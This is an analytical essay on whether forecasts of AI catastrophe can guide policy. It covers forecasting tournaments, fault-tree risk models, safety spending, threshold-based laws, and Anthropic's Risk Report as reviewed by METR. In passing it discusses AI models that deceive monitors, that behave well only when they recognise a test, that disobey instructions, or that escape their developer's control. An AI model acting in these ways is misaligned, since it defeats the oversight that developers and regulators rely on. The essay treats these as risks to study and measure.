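The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such figures. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can accept, especially when the cost falls unevenly, as it would if a government banned the open release of AI models. A forecaster could supply those reasons in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all of them fail for extinction from AI:

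- **Past cases.** Car insurers use the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a *reference class*. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **A tested theory.** Astronomers can work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones because the physics is well understood. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.
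- **Personal judgment.** A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust without an explanation. But a record on elections says little about AI, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

A 2022 forecasting tournament has been used to illustrate the weakness of personal judgment. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more, at least 100 times the estimates of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. Participants debated for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

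Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring cannot catch people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1 percent. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

That number is so large because their forecasters predict different events, most of them not rare. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. The main difficulty is finding a thousand rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe. AI systems that make forecasts face the same difficulty. By July 2026, they had probably matched superforecasters on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models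 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That record does not cover events unlike any on the benchmark.

### What stated probabilities are good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much they disagree. Someone who gives a number can be held to it and can say in advance which events would change it.

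Suppose a pessimist gives a 60 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out a major city within three years, and an optimist gives 5 percent. An official who finds them equally credible should raise the pessimist's credibility from 50 percent to 92 percent if the attack happens, and lower it to about 30 percent if it does not. The official can therefore learn whom to trust more without waiting for a catastrophe. But the blackout tests only whether AI can do serious damage, and the two could still disagree about whether such damage would ever kill a tenth of humanity.

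Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe can command agreement, which is what makes a probability inestimable. Officials can still use the estimates, because even the lowest can justify a precaution that imposes little burden. Their objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions that only the higher estimates would justify.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it or to forecast its risks. However, most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

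### Being right about progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

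Some forecasts did not underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of that year's test scores were mostly close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised that to 75 percent. The boldest forecasts overestimated the pace of progress but were often closer than the cautious ones.

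These results bear on catastrophe through the Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and that someone gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Using the median estimates of 2 and 10 percent, that person should put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6 percent. If recent progress raises the chance of the rapid scenario to 80 percent, the figure becomes 8.4 percent. (Rapid progress here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at physical as well as mental tasks, so success in mathematics alone does not establish it.)

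This is a reason to distrust low estimates from people who expected slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent, while experts put it at 12 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The mistake Todd found may explain some of that gap. But someone can give a low estimate without being wrong about capabilities if they expect both rapid progress and effective safeguards.

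Surprising capabilities do not always have surprising consequences. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A good record of predicting AI test scores is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about AI's effects on the world, and even weaker evidence of good judgment about whether people would stop a disaster in time. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

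### Building an estimate from scenarios

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which rarely melt down. They estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it into smaller failures that they can study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975, using two methods that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial fault and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard might hold or fail.

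If a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails independently 1 time in 100, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If either failure is enough, the chance is about 1 in 50. If both safeguards fail because of the same flaw, it is 1 in 100. An AI system that could deceive one monitor might well deceive another built in the same way.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to combine detailed scenarios with estimates of this kind. They say most published work measures only what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is one input to a risk estimate, which must also account for who would attack, which targets they would choose and how much damage would follow. Where data are missing, experts supply the numbers, preferably after answering test questions that show how reliable their judgments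 are.

Here is such a chain for a loss of control, with invented numbers. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, someone builds AI that could overpower human control | 50% | 90% |
| A widely used system of this kind pursues goals its developers did not intend | 10% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
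| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 10% | 50% |
| **All four** | **0.05%** | **11%** |

No single step has a range wider than a factor of five, but the final range spans a factor of 225. That range is right if one expert is optimistic at every step and another is pessimistic at every step, as people with opposed views of technology often are. If mistakes at different steps are unrelated, some will cancel out. Treating each range as a 90 percent interval, with errors that multiply, then gives a final range of about 0.2 to 3 percent, a factor of 17.

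Chains can also mislead when people treat connected steps as independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was more likely to survive the later ones. In the AI example, a system capable of defeating every safeguard would probably be more capable of killing people, so the last step should have a higher probability than it would for an average system.

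The chain is more useful for choosing research than for producing a final number because, unlike a direct guess at the chance of catastrophe, it shows how much a finding about one step would change the estimate. For example, if tests showed that safeguards fail no more than 20 percent of the time, the high estimate would fall from 11 to 4.5 percent.

### Open problems in the models

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems. One is that the engineers' methods depend on someone listing the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable to expect for a reactor but not for general-purpose AI that people use for almost anything. Others are how to combine several models, how to collect experts' judgments, how to check an estimate of something that has never happened, and who should build and audit the models. The European Union's code of practice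 for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

One method the paper considers is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how each event affects the probability of others. It handles connected steps better than a simple chain and can be updated with evidence from tests or accidents. But it needs many more estimates. An event with four possible causes, each present or absent, requires 16 probabilities, and experts may have little basis for most of them.

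Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including aviation and nuclear power, set fixed requirements for the worst outcomes in addition to using probabilities. Doing the same for AI would avoid much of the dispute over numbers, but developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems would meet such requirements, because nobody fully understands how trained systems work internally.

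### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

A fault tree covers only the disasters that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find more. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. Officials would then combine the results, and the process would repeat with new stories.

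One mathematical model treats losses as random events, each with its own cost, and divides them into events that have happened, events that people have imagined and events that nobody has imagined. Suppose familiar AI failures cost $200 million each and occur once every two years, while an imagined disaster would cost $1 trillion and occur once in 1,000 years. An analyst who uses only past losses would report an average loss of $100 million a year. Including the imagined disaster raises the average to $1.1 billion. Each new scenario moves an event out of the unimagined group, but nobody can tell how many remain there.

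Terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance program asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. It did not ask how likely the attack was, so the precedent supports only half of the proposal.

Underwriters have no special knowledge of how likely an unprecedented disaster is. They also tend to charge more when experts disagree, so their figures might reflect both the probability and their dislike of uncertainty about it. Keynes similarly thought that the Lloyd's election rates were prices and not probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain exaggerated fears by exposing implausible steps. Such stories may have that effect on careful readers, but memories of the 1918 pandemic made officials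 more alarmed about swine flu, and a vivid story about AI could also increase alarm.

Officials who distrust the underwriters' probabilities could still use their cost estimates to work out a break-even probability.

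## What is spent on AI risk and how to rank it against other risks

A break-even probability tells an official whether a precaution is worth its cost. To rank AI against other hazards, the official also has to know what institutions already spend on it and what another dollar would achieve. The public sums are small:

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models and funding research | About £66 million in 2025–26 |
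| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models and writing guidance | Up to $10 million in 2024, its first budget |
| EU AI Office | One contract for technical help with the safety of the most powerful models | About €9 million, offered in 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | One call for technical safety research | $40 million, announced in 2025 |

The EU figure covers a single contract because the AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it, so its full budget would be a poor measure of safety spending. The British institute also receives outside money. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend, has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5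 million fund for research on threats such as misuse.

AI developers spend far more than the British institute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be about $80 billion a year, or about 900 times the British institute's annual budget. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so a safety program costing $1 billion a year would use less than 1 percent of that each year.

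Developers seldom publish a total for safety spending, and it would be hard to define one because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Promises to fund safety work are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this research a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

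Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to the company's sacrifices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticized Anthropic for signing $500 billion of computing deals and using AI heavily to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that the company had accepted strict safeguards against biological misuse, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and given 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly. But outsiders can't compare them with the computing deals without dollar figures for each step. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects, but this duty doesn't set an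 amount to spend.

A low ratio of safety spending to capital spending does not establish neglect. Airlines spend far more on aircraft than on accident investigators, but this does not mean they neglect crashes. The ratio does show that money is available, and that the people building the hazard could most easily pay for precautions.

### Rules that use thresholds

Governments can also require developers to take precautions, at little public expense. They have mostly avoided the dispute over probabilities by basing their rules on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it.

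Developers used this approach first. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets tests for it. If the tests indicate that a model has the ability, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing it. The framework doesn't require anyone to estimate how many novices want such a weapon.

The European Union's AI Act mainly sorts AI systems by use, as Fry (2025) describes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. The act bans some uses, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, and leaves most others alone. Providers of high-risk systems must estimate how likely harm is in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Fry objects that some AI presents deep uncertainty, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of the harm.

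The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the code of practice that accompanies the act, developers of these models define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must do so for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

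California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its likelihood, which only the word "material" addresses. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours.

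Thresholds let regulators act while experts still disagree, but choosing a sensible level depends partly on how likely harm is above and below it. Thresholds also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years developers could match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations with an eighth as many, without reaching the threshold.

Tests of ability can fail in the opposite way. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate AI research have "saturated", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. When models score near the top of a test, it can no longer distinguish those slightly above the threshold from those far above it. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, but the same post says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of them, an automated filter that blocks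 dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, which went unnoticed for eleven months.

A safety policy also needs to say what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a rigid promise would have been bad, but outsiders now know less about what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold.

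### Judging a risk "low" without a number

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer argues that a risk is acceptable when it has no reliable probability. One part concerns *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The worst version is a severe hidden fault that affects the model's behavior in most situations. The report calls this "very unlikely" and gives four arguments:

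- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- Tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

How far these arguments together lower the probability depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and that each argument alone would lower someone's estimate from 50 percent to that figure. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 1.8 percent. If they share a weakness, they may lower it little further than the strongest argument alone, which gives 20 percent. They could share a weakness if models recognize tests and behave well during them. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of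 its report, since models may notice tests more often than it believes.

The report adds that catastrophic harm from such a fault is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means a 65 percent chance, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.6 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second. The numbers assigned to these phrases are invented, but they show that readers could agree with every phrase in the argument and still reach results that differ more than tenfold.

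Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

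The reason a risk is rated low matters more than the rating. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low when the next model is released, but one that is low because the models are too weak will rise as they improve. A method that can't detect that rise will keep rating the risk as low.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's staff later received much wider access, but this helped less than one might expect.

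Automated research is the clearest example. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered the risk of its models automating AI research with catastrophic results, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In August, Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For this review, METR saw extensive private data, most of which the public cannot check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted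 a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect secrets that could help its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

A risk rating of "low" is enough to decide whether a model needs more safeguards under a company's own policy, but it is too imprecise to set a budget. Someone might call an annual probability of either 0.01 percent or 3 percent low, but for a $10 trillion loss, the first means an average loss of $1 billion a year and the second $300 billion.

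### Which hazards AI resembles

Asteroids and eruptions attracted little money partly because nobody organized to ask for it, whereas AI has organized money on both sides. The campaign group Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives to discourage AI regulation, more than the British institute spends in a year. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and by October pro-safety groups had become a major source of funding, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported the same shift. AI companies have also hired more lobbying help in Washington, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a spike in their lobbying in the third quarter to the prospect of greater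 regulation.

Precautions against AI can delay products that companies have borrowed heavily to build, whereas no industry loses money when NASA looks for asteroids. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) suspects instead that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Both could be right, since a company may resist rules that burden it and welcome those that burden its competitors. Either way, a developer's public warnings are weak evidence about the size of the danger.

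The year 2000 computer bug also worried the public and had no agreed probability, and companies spent freely on it. But they were protecting their own payroll and billing, while an AI developer would bear only a small part of the losses from a worldwide catastrophe. All of Anthropic's $131 billion would cover 1.3 percent of a $10 trillion loss. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing such a catastrophe, even if it knows the exact probability.

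Public spending on AI risk in 2026 looks more like spending on engineered pathogens in 2001, when specialists were worried, governments spent modestly and no large attack had occurred. If it follows the same course, spending will rise soon after the first disaster and go mainly toward preventing a repeat. The US government shows signs of acting earlier this time. Its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026 and, as Hashim and Irwin report, commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. These steps commit little money, but gathering information first is reasonable if spending follows when the information warrants it.

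### What a $1 billion program has to achieve

Suppose AI might cause a $10 trillion loss, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output. A government is considering a program that costs $1 billion a year. Its average saving is

annual probability × share of the risk removed × $10 trillion

The program breaks even at an annual probability of 1 percent if it removes one hundredth of the risk, and at 0.1 percent if it removes one tenth. Tenfold uncertainty about how much of the risk the program removes therefore matters as much as tenfold uncertainty about the probability of the hazard, although the public debate is nearly all about the hazard.

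Breaking even is also too low a standard for ranking, because the government could spend the same $1 billion on something else. Floods and storms make a good comparison, since their probabilities are well known. Healy and Malhotra's estimate was that each dollar of preparedness against natural disasters saved about $15 in the long run, with a statistical range that started at about $3. The AI program would need these annual probabilities to do as well:

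| Share of AI risk removed | To break even | To match $3 per dollar | To match $15 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10% | 30% | Impossible |
| One hundredth | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| One tenth | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The forecasters' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity imply a probability of roughly 0.02 to 0.2 percent a year, depending on how fast AI progresses and which deadline one uses. Most of the probabilities in the table are higher than that, but they assume a loss of $10 trillion, which is far too small for such an event. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and even at $1 million per life, much less than US agencies use, the loss is $800 trillion. Every probability in the table then falls by a factor of 80. A program that removes one hundredth of the risk breaks even at about 0.013 percent, below all the forecasters' estimates,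 and matches the $15 return on flood preparedness at about 0.19 percent, near the top of their range. A program that removes one tenth of the risk matches that return at about 0.019 percent, near the bottom.

So if the forecasters are roughly right and the lives are valued at that amount, the program is worth funding. Whether it should come before levees depends mainly on how well the program works.

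The evidence on that is poor. An engineer can calculate how much a higher levee reduces flooding. AI researchers can measure whether a new training method makes today's models deceive people less often, but nobody has measured how far this lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe and the effectiveness of the research may also be linked. There might, for example, be two equally likely cases. In one, AI is fairly easy to control, the annual probability of the $10 trillion loss is 0.2 percent, and the program removes a tenth of that probability. In the other, AI is very hard to control, the probability is 1.8 percent, and the program removes only a thousandth of it. Multiplying the average probability by the average effectiveness gives a saving of about $5 billion a year. Calculating the saving in each case and then averaging gives $1.1 billion, barely more than the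 cost. If safety research works best when the danger is lowest, an analyst who estimates danger and effectiveness separately can therefore overestimate its value several times over.

The result also depends on whose losses count. The British institute costs about $88 million a year. If the $10 trillion loss has a 0.1 percent annual probability, the institute has to remove just under 1 percent of the risk for the worldwide benefit to cover its cost. Britain would suffer only about 3 percent of the loss, so the institute would have to remove about 29 percent of the risk for the benefit to Britain alone to cover its cost. For this reason, national budgets for a worldwide hazard will tend to be too small, whatever officials believe about its probability.

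### Reasons to rank AI higher than its evidence suggests

People who permanently lost control of AI could not try again, whereas a town can rebuild after a flood and raise its levee. This irreversibility is a good reason to start early, but analysts can easily count it twice. An analyst who has valued the loss of the whole future at hundreds of trillions of dollars has already included its permanence and should not add a premium for it. Irreversibility is a reason to rank AI above floods, but not above engineered pandemics or nuclear war, to which the same argument applies.

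The speed of AI development strengthens the case for spending on its risks. Oregon waited 28 years after the discovery of the buried marshes before it committed large sums to strengthening schools, and the fault did not rupture in that time. AI may not allow such a long delay. METR's verdict on the models of July 15 came out 16 weeks later, which is long enough for a newer model to replace them in the fast-moving part of the field. If a program needs four years to become useful and clear warning comes two years before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will be two years late.

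Fast change can also reduce the value of early work. If research on today's systems loses half its value every year, only a sixteenth remains after four years. This is more a reason to invest in things that keep their value than a reason to wait. Examples include trained staff, computing power for public researchers and the legal right to inspect models. A detailed plan for controlling a particular kind of system is a riskier investment.

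Information about AI is also cheap compared with what depends on it. Suppose better tests and a record of incidents cost $20 million a year and have a 5 percent chance each year of showing that a $1 billion program is aimed at the wrong problem. They would save an average of $50 million a year, but only if the evidence were clear enough to change somebody's mind. METR had unusually good access, yet its researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure how to interpret what they saw. More tests of the same sort would be worth less than deciding in advance which result would count as bad news.

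### Reasons to rank it lower

Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman, that an unlimited loss would justify unlimited spending on every hazard, applies to AI too. Someone who values the whole human future at a billion billion dollars should fund the $1 billion program if the annual probability of losing that future is one in ten million and the program removes one hundredth of the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, and that a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance would rightly have to show evidence.

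Capping the loss, as Weitzman suggested, removes most of this problem. With a loss of $10 trillion, the case for the $1 billion program requires a probability of 0.1 or 1 percent, and people insure their houses against risks of that size. AI risk also differs from the alien invasion because researchers can examine its mechanism step by step, and some current systems already disobey instructions in tests.

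Narayanan and Kapoor also object that scoring rules can encourage forecasters to overestimate rare risks. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while exaggerating a rare danger brings only a very small one. An unsure forecaster therefore has good reason to report the top of their range. This may inflate some estimates, though the incentive should be weak when nobody will be alive to score the forecast. The possible inflation is a reason to check whether a program is still worth its cost at a tenth of the stated probability. The $1 billion program is, assuming one-tenth effectiveness and an $800 trillion loss.

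Restrictions on AI may also do harm by delaying medical research, leaving a few companies with more power or moving development to countries that take less care. They also cost more than research does. A rule that lowered world output by 0.1 percent would cost nearly $120 billion a year. If it removed a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss, it would break even only if the annual probability of that loss were about 12 percent. If it removed half the risk, the break-even probability would be about 2.4 percent. This is a serious objection to such rules, but it doesn't show that AI should rank lower, because a hazard can come first for research and outside testing without justifying a ban.

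Some critics fear that work on catastrophic AI risk will take money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Fry argues that the notion of risk itself repeats dominant views about whose interests matter and leaves out marginalized groups. There is some evidence of such competition. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would no longer focus on bias. But the whole £66 million is only about £1 per British resident, so cutting it would do little for anyone else. The time of the few officials who understand the technology is probably scarcer than money, and they can save some of it by choosing measures that address present and future harms together.

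### Measures that pay at most probabilities, and their limits

Some precautions are worth taking almost regardless of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Hospitals and power companies that strengthen their computers against AI-assisted attacks also stop ordinary criminals. Laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to engineer an epidemic, whether or not the customer used a chatbot. Protecting a model from theft preserves its owner's investment, and incident reports help insurers price coverage for everyday failures.

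Ordinary savings can greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a measure. Suppose one of these measures costs $100 million a year and removes a thousandth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Without other benefits, it breaks even if the annual probability of that loss is 1 percent. If it also prevents $80 million a year of ordinary losses, the reduction in catastrophic risk has to cover only the remaining $20 million, and the break-even probability falls to 0.2 percent. If ordinary savings exceed $100 million, the measure is worth buying even for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible. Officials can defend such a measure to a skeptical budget committee without convincing it that a catastrophe is likely.

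These measures mostly work against harms that resemble familiar ones. They would do much less about a model that escaped its developer's control, particularly one used only inside the company, where no customer or regulator would see the early signs. Outside evaluators with access to the company can cover part of that gap. Reducing the risk that remains after cheap testing may require slower development or limits on computing power, and whether those are worthwhile depends on the disputed probability. Suppose a one-year delay by every leading developer would cost $500 billion and remove a fifth of the total risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe, over the whole period of danger, was above 25 percent. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is 2.5 percent. Informed people disagree about whether the chance is above or below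 each threshold, so officials have to decide whom to believe whichever measure they choose.

A delay by one company would achieve much less, because its rivals would continue. Anthropic has called for pacing the most advanced development, but Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will act only if the whole industry does. That position is understandable, but if every developer takes it, nobody slows down. Governments could solve this with an agreement that requires all developers to delay once a model crosses a stated threshold, so that none has to delay before then. The agreement would have to define what counts as crossing, and even METR, with more access than any regulator is likely to get soon, could conclude only that a crossing was plausible.
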